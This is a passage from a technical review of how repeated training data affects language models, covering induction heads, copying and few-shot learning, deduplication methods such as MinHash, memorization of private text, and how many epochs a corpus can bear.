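Suppose a training document contains the same paragraph ten times and appears only once in training. From the second copy onward, nearly every token has already appeared in the context, and the token that followed it before almost always follows it again. Repetition is therefore both very frequent and very reliable, so the document should strengthen induction heads. Once those heads work, the document probably adds little memorization, because the model predicts the later copies well by copying, and their low loss produces only small updates. Early in training, before the heads have formed, all ten copies would also push the model to memorize the paragraph.

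The closest experiment in real pretraining mostly used models with a different kind of attention, linear attention, which compresses the context into a fixed-size memory. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. In the last fifth of training, they copied passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same context. At a repetition rate of 10%, the linear models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 10.9 percentage points, while general language modelling got slightly worse.

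The arrangement of the copies also mattered. In one of the linear models, scattered passages gave 31.1% accuracy on extraction, compared with 28.6% when Lindqvist and Orvieto appended a second copy of the whole sequence, and loss increased by similar amounts. Ten full copies in a row may therefore teach copying less well than shorter passages that recur among other text. In-context repetition can also improve recall late in training, long after induction heads normally form. But Lindqvist and Orvieto measured recall, not prefix-matching scores, and linear-attention models may retrieve text by means other than induction heads.

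### One document in ten contexts

If the document instead has no repeated paragraphs but appears in ten separate contexts, the model can exploit the repetition only by memorizing the text. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes a consistent finding that models are more likely to reproduce a text when it is repeated during training, and that larger models need fewer repetitions.

The document still contains repetition within each context, but this can become less useful for learning to copy as the model memorizes the document. In the Harry Potter paragraph, for example, a working induction head helps predict the second "Dursley" the first few times the paragraph appears in training. Once the model has memorized the paragraph, it can predict [ley] without copying, so the loss on that token is close to zero and the token no longer does much to strengthen the head.

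Lost practice can't explain all of the damage, however. If the repeated subset makes up 10% of the tokens and provides no practice at copying, the model still gets 90% of the normal amount from other text. Losing the other 10% should hardly matter to heads that form in the first few percent of training. For copying to suffer as much as it did, memorization must also do active harm, by competing for capacity or interfering with other updates.

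Whether ten copies are enough to cause harm depends on the size of the model and how much of the data repeats. Ten copies of a single document would make no measurable difference to a large training run. If 10% of the tokens came from documents that each appeared ten times, the number of copies would be below the harmful range that Hernandez and colleagues fitted for a model with 800 million parameters, but within their much less certain range for one with 175 billion.

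### A web template with changing names

A template combines both kinds of repetition. For example, a million pages might read "Welcome to the profile of [name]. Contact [name] here", with a different name on each page. The model can memorize the fixed words because they recur across contexts, but it can get the second mention of the name only from the context. This is close to Zucchet and colleagues' repetition across sequences, in which the setting recurs and the answer changes, so it could help the model learn to copy.

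This template might not teach the induction rule, though. After "Contact", a head could find the name by attending to whatever follows "profile of", which works only for this template and doesn't require matching the current token to an earlier occurrence. Prefix matching becomes useful within the name, if the name has several tokens and the first has already been repeated. A template with long, unusual names should therefore teach prefix matching better than one with short, common names. If the name appears only once on each page, there is nothing to copy, and the pages are repeated text except for one unpredictable name.

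All this is inference from simpler experiments, and it suggests that the split between in-context and cross-document repetition is a little too coarse. Cross-document repetition is most likely to hurt copying when the text the model would need to copy stays the same across documents.

### An experiment with both kinds of repetition

Repeating a subset of the training data could, in principle, make induction heads form sooner and still leave them weaker at the end of training. Aoyama and colleagues saw a steeper rise and stronger heads, but no clear change in timing. Zucchet and colleagues measured how soon an ability appeared, and warned that the advantage does not last. Hernandez and colleagues report scores only for finished models.

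No study seems to have varied both in-context repetition and repetition of a subset of the training data in language pretraining while tracking induction heads throughout training. The recall experiments vary both kinds of repetition, but they use an artificial task and don't repeat whole sequences.

A small version of this experiment looks feasible. In Aoyama and colleagues' two-layer models, induction heads began to form after about 50 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, so a run of 1 billion tokens leaves plenty of training in which later damage could appear. For a model with 50 million parameters, the loss-peak formula in Chudnovsky and colleagues' 2026 study puts the worst repeat count at roughly 900. This is within the range of about 200 to 7,200 repeats given by Hernandez and colleagues' separate fit for that size. At 900 repeats and a repeated fraction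 of 10%, the repeated subset would hold about 110,000 tokens. One could train models with and without this subset, each at a low and a high level of in-context repetition, and measure prefix matching and copying throughout training, using several random seeds. If extra in-context repetition protected the heads from the repeated subset, the subset would do less damage at the high level.

Another experiment could repeat the same documents but change the characters' names in every copy, keeping them consistent within each document. The model could still memorize almost all of the text, but it would have to copy the names from earlier in the document. If copying recovered, then being able to memorize the names instead of copying them would be an important part of the problem. If copying did not improve, memorizing the rest of the text would be the likelier cause.

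## What a model loses when its induction heads are weak

Because copying and prefix matching got worse together, Hernandez and colleagues saw more support for the idea that induction heads are the source of in-context learning in general, which Olsson and colleagues had proposed but not settled. But copying and prefix matching would also decline together if induction heads did nothing except copy. Deciding between the two views requires testing copying separately from other uses of context, as several later studies did.

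### Tasks with and without the answer in the context

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a context. Most researchers use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model has to solve a new case without any change to its parameters.

In an extractive task, the answer is somewhere in the context. For example, the model might have to infer from earlier examples that it should pick the first word in each list of three. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply the answer itself. It can't complete "Peru: Lima, Norway: Oslo, Kenya:" by copying, because "Nairobi" isn't in the context.

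### Function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small group of attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. For each task, they averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with that average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

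$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ the head's output, $\bar a$ its average for the task, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the probability of the right answer $y$. The function-vector heads are those with the highest scores across tasks, and the sum of their average outputs is the task's function vector. Adding this vector to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised its accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. (They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.)

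In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score overlapped by at most 15%, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. However, function-vector heads typically ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top 2% of one kind when removing the other.

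In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. In all but the smaller models, the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Some of the models damaged by repeated data were even smaller, so these results may not carry over to them.

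Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and in two related models that reuse layers. Few-shot learning depended more on induction heads in the two related models than in the ordinary one, so the balance varies with architecture.

The main evidence that induction heads do matter for in-context learning comes from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In one task, Llama-3-8B was given ten sequences of letters, labelled "Foo" or "Bar" depending on whether they followed a pattern such as A B A B, and had to label another. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, close to chance, while removing random heads cut it only to 85.9%. Yin and Steinhardt attribute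 such results to the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

The same researchers also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy still fell to 65.3%. This doesn't rule out the overlap with function-vector heads, because those heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which are in the same positions. The right label was almost always in the prompt, so the result also fits the view that induction heads mainly copy.

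More recent evidence that induction heads play a broad role has similar problems. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a large drop in in-context learning after removing heads with high prefix-matching scores from SpiritLM, a model of speech and text, but overlap between these heads and function-vector heads could explain some of the drop. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing a single induction head affected in-context learning in some small models, but its test of in-context learning was completing a copied sequence.

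### Training without the tokens that induction can predict

Removing heads from a finished model doesn't show whether the model needed them earlier in training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. If function-vector heads have to start as induction heads, early damage to induction heads could harm abstractive tasks too.

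Şahin and colleagues tested this with a training method they call HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens and ignored the loss at every position in the set

$$\mathcal{M}=\{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}.$$

A token therefore doesn't count toward the loss if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already appeared in the context. In the second "Dursley" of the Harry Potter paragraph, [D] still counts because it follows "Mr" instead of "Mrs", but [urs] and [ley] do not. The model can still use every token in the context to predict others. The rule removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

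A model with weak induction heads ended up 66% less accurate at repeating a sequence of 25 random tokens than an ordinary model trained on the same text. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Accuracy also fell on extractive tasks, from 94.9% to 19.1% at choosing the first of three words and from 72.0% to 19.9% at finding a person's name in a text.

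Ignoring almost a third of the tokens could harm a model regardless of which tokens they were. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model for 5,000 steps with the same number of ignored tokens in each context, chosen at random. It copied random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same step. Its loss on unseen text was 2.70 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for HAPAX. The choice of tokens therefore caused the damage. The main runs lasted 19,900 steps, about four times as long, so this test provides little evidence about the final few-shot results.

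### Abstractive accuracy survives

Şahin and colleagues then gave both finished models 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance and the model can copy it. In a second version of the test, they used only examples whose answers differed from the right one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

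| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering from a passage (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
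| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

HAPAX's standard average is slightly lower than the ordinary model's, 19.5% against 20.6%, because it does much worse on three tasks. Without those tasks, HAPAX averages about 20.4% and the ordinary model about 18.8%. One of the three is sentiment classification, where the ordinary model scored 64.6% with standard prompts but 2.7% when the right label did not appear in any of the examples. It had apparently been picking from the labels in the prompt.

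Leaving the right answer out of the examples also biases the test, because it penalizes models that copy. HAPAX is biased against copying. Under its masking rule, the token that followed the current token earlier in the context is never the right answer at a position that counts toward the loss, so training rewards the model for avoiding that token. This probably explains why its accuracy on sentiment rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right label was missing from the examples. It may also explain part of its high loss on ordinary text.

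Word forms and translation therefore give the cleanest comparison, since excluding the answer makes almost no difference there. HAPAX did better on both. The overall pattern also held in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, where HAPAX scored 25.2% against 23.0% on standard prompts and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded.

Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and they mattered more for abstractive tasks than heads with high prefix-matching scores did. They can evidently form without the usual earlier surge of strong induction heads, though some weak prefix matching remained and could have helped.

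A stricter version of the method also ignored near-copies, such as a word repeated with a different capital letter, and removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, and abstractive accuracy fell too, to 10.9% on standard prompts and 12.8% with the answer excluded. Şahin and colleagues suspect that the heavier masking also removed useful training unrelated to copying, but testing this would require a control that masks the same share of tokens at random. Absolute accuracy was also low on many tasks in every version, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to the stronger few-shot abilities of large models.

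### What the loss at token 500 measures

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. Under HAPAX, this difference stayed near zero early in training and then became negative, so by this measure the model had no in-context learning. It still solved abstractive tasks about as well as the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues recalculated the difference using only samples in which copying could predict neither token. The ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The usual measure mostly tracks copying because the model has more text to copy from when it predicts later tokens.

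Hernandez and colleagues made a similar comparison of early and late positions and reported that repeated data damages general in-context learning less than copying. Because ordinary text contains so much repetition, the milder damage could just be the same copying damage, averaged over text that also includes tokens no model could copy.

### More induction without better few-shot learning

Strengthening induction heads may not improve few-shot learning if weak ones don't necessarily harm it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. At first, an exercise came before about half of the natural text sequences, and the rate fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size used the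 same amount of compute, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises moved induction heads into earlier layers, but few-shot results stayed about the same. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple few-shot tasks taken mostly from the function-vector work. It also had the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss, a measure of prediction error), 14.1 compared with 14.9.

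The researchers then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, accuracy on the simple tasks fell by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model trained with forward copying exercises. Removing random heads lowered accuracy by only 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. Sabry and Belz conclude that a head can show the induction pattern without being "load-bearing" (needed for the model's performance). They suggest that the exercises created redundant heads that could replace one another.

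The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had more heads with positive induction scores, 12 against 6, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger scores bring no benefit. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17%, which shows how noisy the measurements are. Sabry and Belz also selected heads by induction score alone, so they may have removed some function-vector heads. Still, the distinction matters for repeated data, because a fall in a model's prefix-matching score could come from losing spare heads or from losing the one that does most of the copying, and the score alone doesn't show which.

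### Implications for models trained on repeated data

Based on these studies, damaged induction heads should make a model worse at copying and at tasks whose answer is in the prompt, but not necessarily at in-context learning in general. This conclusion is narrower than the one Hernandez and colleagues drew.

Worse copying is still a serious fault. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models*, about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, have appeared earlier in their 4,000-token context. Many of these are common words that a model could predict without copying, but others are names, quotations and variables in code. People also often use language models to sort a passage into categories listed in the prompt, and this was one of the abilities HAPAX damaged most.

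HAPAX differs from training on repeated data, however, because it removes a reason to learn copying without adding pressure to memorize. A small repeated subset adds that pressure while leaving most of the practice at copying in place. The pressure could also damage function-vector heads, stored facts or the previous-token heads that induction depends on. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads from Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model brought accuracy close to zero, so damage to those heads could impair much more than copying.

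The 2022 study has no few-shot results to show whether the disproportionate harm is confined to copying. One could test this by giving extractive and abstractive tasks to a model trained on a repeated subset and to a smaller control model with the same loss on unseen text. If the damaged model did worse than the control only on the extractive tasks, the disproportionate harm would be confined to copying. If it also did worse on abstractive tasks such as word forms and translation, where the answer rarely appears in the prompt, memorization must have damaged something besides the induction heads.

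## What deduplication practice took from this evidence

Developers were already removing duplicates from training data when Hernandez and colleagues published their study in May 2022. Later papers cite it mainly for the rise in loss and rarely for its findings on induction heads. Some also apply its warning about repeating a small subset to repeating a whole corpus, which is much less harmful.

### Finding exact and near duplicates

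In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found duplicates in all four English datasets they searched: C4 (filtered web pages), RealNews (news articles), Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) and LM1B (single sentences of news commentary). The builders of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times in C4.

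Their first method removes any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so they joined the whole dataset into one sequence and sorted all its suffixes alphabetically. A suffix is everything from some position to the end. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same text, like "ana" and "anana", end up next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeated passage.

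This misses many pages that differ only in a few scattered names or dates. For those, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how many 5-grams (runs of five consecutive tokens) two documents share. The Jaccard index $s$ is the number of 5-grams in both documents divided by the number in either. If a hash function gives every 5-gram a pseudo-random number, the chance that two documents have the same lowest number is equal to $s$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a long list of numbers, which the method splits into $r$ groups of $b$. Two documents are possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one group, which happens with probability

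$$1-(1-s^b)^r.$$

The study used $b = 20$ and $r = 450$, which make this probability 99.5% for $s = 0.8$, 30% for $s = 0.7$ and under 2% for $s = 0.6$. A slower comparison of the full texts then confirms or rejects each match.

| Dataset | Documents that are near duplicates | Tokens in exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.4% | 2.8% |

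The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. When a model trained on the original data generated text without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens belonged to passages memorized from training. Deduplication reduced this share by a factor of ten. Deduplication never made perplexity on unseen text worse, and in some cases it lowered perplexity by up to 10%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.1 nats.

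Most near-duplicate clusters in C4 were pairs, although 280 had more than 5,000 documents. For a model of this size, the damaging range that Hernandez and colleagues later fitted runs from about 30 to 1,300 repeats. Most duplicates in C4 were therefore repeated too few times to do that kind of damage, which may be why removing them didn't help more.

Hernandez and colleagues open their paper by citing the work of Lee and colleagues as evidence that duplicates greatly impair performance on downstream tasks. This overstates the evidence, because Lee and colleagues measured perplexity and memorization and explicitly left downstream tasks aside.

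### Standard practice by early 2022

The second early source was DeepMind's December 2021 report on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. DeepMind also trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on different versions of its data. Hernandez and colleagues say these comparisons clearly showed the benefit of both exact and fuzzy deduplication, and that little other public work had quantified such choices.

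In April 2022, a month before the repeated-data study, EleutherAI described its 20-billion-parameter model in *GPT-NeoX-20B*. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote there that the developers of nearly every larger model they knew of had either deduplicated their data or described it too vaguely to tell whether they had. They named GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 as the exceptions. GPT-3 may not have been one, since Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) report in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* that OpenAI used MinHash to remove about 10% of GPT-3's data.

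The induction-head result therefore can't have started the practice. At most, it gave developers another reason to continue.

### The privacy motive

Developers also deduplicate because models can output private text from their training data, such as phone numbers. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how this risk grows with the number of copies. They applied the usual continuation test to GPT-Neo models with up to 6 billion parameters, using passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the training data. They required an exact match for 50 tokens.

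The share of passages the models reproduced grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to a GPT-2 model, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The models also reproduced some passages that had only a few copies, so Carlini and colleagues warn that deduplication can't prevent leaks entirely. At about the same time, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied the same relationship in text that models generated without such a prompt.

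The duplicates that most harm privacy are not always the ones that most increase loss. When the repeated fraction is fixed, loss on unseen text peaks at an intermediate repeat count and then falls, but Carlini and colleagues found no such fall in memorization up to 900 copies. The wedding sentence makes up about 0.003% of C4, so it probably has no measurable effect on average loss, but a model that sees it 61,000 times will very likely memorize it. A developer who removed only the duplicates that raise loss would leave many of the passages that are easiest to extract.

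### How corpus builders cite the 2022 study

Hernandez and colleagues hoped to offer "some insights and potential diagnostics" to people who design large datasets. They also warned developers of very large models not to overfit good sources such as Wikipedia and books. They did not report that any developer had acted on these suggestions.

In describing RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, Penedo and colleagues cite the loss results for the claim that repeated data does more harm as models grow. They also cite them, along with Lee and colleagues' work, for the claim that duplicates favour memorization over generalization. The second claim is close to the displacement hypothesis, but their discussion of deduplication does not mention induction heads. They name Lee and colleagues' work as the inspiration for their strict deduplication. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*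 (2023) likewise describes the data work as building on Lee and colleagues.

The reasons given for deduplicating several later corpora don't involve the loss results or induction heads. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) cites Lee and colleagues' findings on memorization and training efficiency. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) mentions better model performance and less memorization. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to many languages, cites Lee and colleagues on efficiency and performance.

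FineWeb2 also brings some repetition back. It keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates, records how large the cluster was, and uses that number to decide how often to repeat the document in training. This method, called rehydration, helped even in languages where deduplication had brought little or no improvement. A page that many sites copy may be better than average, so the number of copies can be useful information even if training on every copy doesn't help.

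Chudnovsky and colleagues list DataComp-LM, another large web corpus, among the corpora whose builders deduplicated aggressively, but that alone doesn't show which evidence persuaded the builders. Chudnovsky and colleagues themselves build on the loss results.

Corpus builders understandably pay little attention to induction heads, because the remedy is the same whether repeated data damages a model's heads or only raises its loss. The finding about heads would matter more if the usual tests missed the harm. At a repeated fraction of 3%, copying worsened far more than average loss did. The FineWeb team compared versions of their corpus on eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense. None of these mainly tests copying from the context, so they could easily have missed such damage.

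Corpus builders also remove some of the repetition that may help induction heads form. The RefinedWeb and FineWeb teams both discard documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases, following rules from the Gopher project. Penedo and colleagues explain in the RefinedWeb paper that such text may cause pathological behaviour in the finished model. MinHash deduplication also removes many templated web pages that differ only in the names. Removing these pages probably does little harm to copying, since ordinary prose still contains plenty of recurring names, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

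### Galactica's four epochs

The clearest disagreement with the 2022 study came six months later in *Galactica* (2022), which describes a family of scientific language models released by Meta. One section is called "Repeated Tokens Considered Not Harmful". The developers trained on 450 billion tokens by going through a corpus of about 106 billion tokens 4.25 times. Loss on unseen text kept falling through four epochs for every model size. Only the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, began to overfit, at the start of the fifth epoch, when the developers stopped training. Results on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks showed no sign of overfitting.

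They called this unexpected given Hernandez and colleagues' loss results, and suggested that carefully chosen text, or scientific text, might tolerate more repetition. A simpler explanation is that they repeated everything about equally often, so no small part of the corpus was especially worth memorizing. They also used dropout and weight decay, which Hernandez and colleagues had not tested as remedies.

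Galactica's falling loss shows that the later epochs were still useful, but without a control model trained on 450 billion fresh tokens, it doesn't show that they were as useful as new text. In the models with 30 and 120 billion parameters, loss also levelled off or rose during an epoch before falling again, and this grew more pronounced with each epoch. Hernandez and colleagues had seen similar plateaus in their runs with heavily repeated data.

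### When deduplication brings little improvement

Black and colleagues reported a similar result for GPT-NeoX-20B. They trained it on the Pile without further deduplication, although the Pile's builders had deliberately included some sources more than once. Loss on unseen text kept falling as the model began its second pass, and they saw no evidence that the duplicates had hurt the model. But they had no model trained on a deduplicated Pile for comparison. They still recommend deduplication for any model that people will use, because it reduces leaks of training data.

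The two versions of Pythia allow a comparison between training on the original Pile and training on a deduplicated copy. According to the RefinedWeb paper, deduplicating the Pile had only a limited effect on zero-shot accuracy. But the deduplicated models saw part of their corpus more than once, so both versions trained on some repeated data.

Penedo and colleagues ran a smaller test on several corpora, training 1-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens before and after deduplication. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks.

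| Corpus | Share removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR-21.09 | 10.8% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| The Pile | 45.3% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR-22.01 | 60.8% | 52.7% | 55.6% |

The improvement was larger for corpora with more duplicates. For C4, whose builders had already removed many duplicates, it was so small that it could be chance.

For the FineWeb dataset, removing more duplicates did not always help. Penedo and colleagues started with about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web and removed near duplicates across all of them, which left 4 trillion. Models trained on a sample of the remaining data did little better than models trained on data that had not been deduplicated. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Good pages tended to reappear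 in later snapshots, so the procedure deleted the old copies and left mostly junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens and gave better models.

Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. The sampling rate in their test supports the first claim. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens, about 1% of the original text, so a page with 100,000 copies would appear about 1,000 times in the training data, and a page with 100 copies about once. For a model of this size (1.7 billion parameters), 1,000 repeats is within the harmful range estimated from Hernandez and colleagues' fit.

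The same arithmetic makes the test a poor guide to the smaller clusters. A developer who trained on all 20 trillion tokens could show the model up to 96 copies of a page, one from each snapshot. That many copies could harm a very large model if such pages made up enough of the data.

### How many epochs a corpus can bear

The main guidance on repeating a whole corpus comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated corpus is worth. For $U$ distinct tokens and $R$ epochs, it is approximately

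$$D' = U\left[1+15\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/15}\right)\right].$$

Under the formula, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth about 10.5, and no number of epochs can be worth more than 16. The largest model's final loss was only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion, and differences on downstream tasks were insignificant up to about four epochs. The formula overestimates the value of extreme repetition, because in some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, loss rose partway through training.

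Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether deduplication helps when text is scarce. Removing every document that shared a 100-character passage with another reduced a corpus of 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, which they repeated four times. Deduplication did not improve downstream results, although filtering worked better on a noisier corpus. They recommend reserving such filters for noisy data.

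Chai and Xiong valued each repeated token by the number of fresh tokens it could replace. If a model trained twice on 1 billion tokens ends with the same loss as one trained once on 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 fresh tokens. Across models with 23 to 361 million parameters and a wide range of training budgets, the value in a second epoch was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell with more epochs. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four or five epochs, while at 300 tokens per parameter it took about ten epochs to fall that far.

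The tolerable number also depends on the amount of distinct text. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Chai and Xiong summarize this range as

$$R^* \approx 4.5\,(U/N)^{0.51},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number on web text stayed near four.

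Galactica offers a check on the formula, although it lies far outside the fitted range. For the largest Galactica model, with 120 billion parameters and 106 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives 4.2 epochs, and the model began to overfit at the start of the fifth. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the formula gives more than eight epochs, and that model showed no overfitting in 4.25. The agreement may be partly luck, since the models and training methods were so different.

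The arrangement of copies can matter more than their number. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, showing each block of text many times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole corpus once per epoch. Changing the order of the blocks within an epoch made almost no difference. Concentrating the same total number of repeats on fewer documents also raised loss. Code suffered more from repetition than prose, so a single limit on repetition for every source would be too strict for some or too loose for others.

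Splitting the same text into different tokens each time it appears can help, but only under heavy repetition. This lowered loss by 0.154 bits per byte after 16 epochs but raised it slightly after four. Chai and Xiong note that the developers of ERNIE 5.0, a 2026 model, use the technique in large-scale pretraining to reduce overfitting to frequent patterns. Chai and Xiong trained their models without weight decay or dropout, so repetition may do less harm under other training methods.

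### Four passes over everything, or a hundred over a little

These results are compatible with the severe damage that repeating a small subset of the data can cause. For example, an 800-million-parameter model with a budget of 100 billion tokens could be trained either on a corpus repeated four times or on the worst mixture from the 2022 study.

| | Whole corpus, four epochs | 10% from a repeated subset |
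|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 25 billion | 90.1 billion |
| Times each document appears | 4 | 100 in the subset, 1 elsewhere |
| Second and later copies, as a share of training | 75% | 9.9% |
| Rise in loss | about 0.005 nats | about 0.2 nats |

The first loss figure is an estimate from a formula that Chai and Xiong fitted to smaller models, and the second comes from Hernandez and colleagues' measurements. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the model with less distinct text and far more copies would still do much better.

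One reason is that the model cannot memorize most of the larger corpus. By the earlier estimates of capacity and information per token, storing its 25 billion tokens would take about 25 times the model's capacity. To lower its loss on that corpus, the model has to keep learning patterns that many documents share. The subset is 250 times smaller and appears 25 times as often, so the model can bring its loss there close to zero.

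Repeating everything also leaves the relative weight of each document unchanged. Chudnovsky and colleagues' linear regression shows this in its simplest form. If every example appears $r$ times and none is unique, then $G = rC_d$ and $S = r^2C_d$, so

$$G^{-1}SG^{-1} = C_d^{-1},$$

and $r$ disappears. Repeating the whole dataset has no effect on the fitted model, whether there are two copies or two thousand. If only some of the examples repeat, the learner gives their accidental patterns too much weight compared with everything else. A neural network can still overfit a corpus it sees too many times, so the comparison only holds for a modest number of epochs.

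Chai and Xiong explain the contrast with a single quantity, $z=(R-1)N/U$, the number of extra epochs divided by the distinct tokens per parameter. It is about 0.1 for the four epochs in the table and about 800 for the repeated subset alone. The larger value correctly points to more damage, but their whole-corpus formula, applied directly to the subset, would predict a rise in loss dozens of times larger than Hernandez and colleagues measured. Chai and Xiong found that the formula overstates the harm from partial repetition about fourfold, even at 32 repeats or fewer.

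A developer therefore needs to know more than the number of epochs, because a run with one nominal epoch can still contain a small subset with hundreds of copies. The RefinedWeb paper reports that developers most often train on curated sources one to five times. That is well below the harmful range for a model with 800 million parameters, but possibly within it for one with 175 billion.

### Duplicates with different wording

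Hash-based methods do not find translations or thorough paraphrases. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether these act like duplicates during training. They translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German, then calculated the parameter updates a model would get from each original and from its translation. In weaker models, the two updates were no more alike than those from unrelated English texts, and sometimes less alike. Their directions became more similar as models became more capable.

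Kazdan and colleagues turn this into an estimate of how much independent training signal a corpus provides. If $n$ documents express $K$ distinct meanings equally often, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in a model's updates that depends on meaning and not on wording, the effective number of documents is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}.$$

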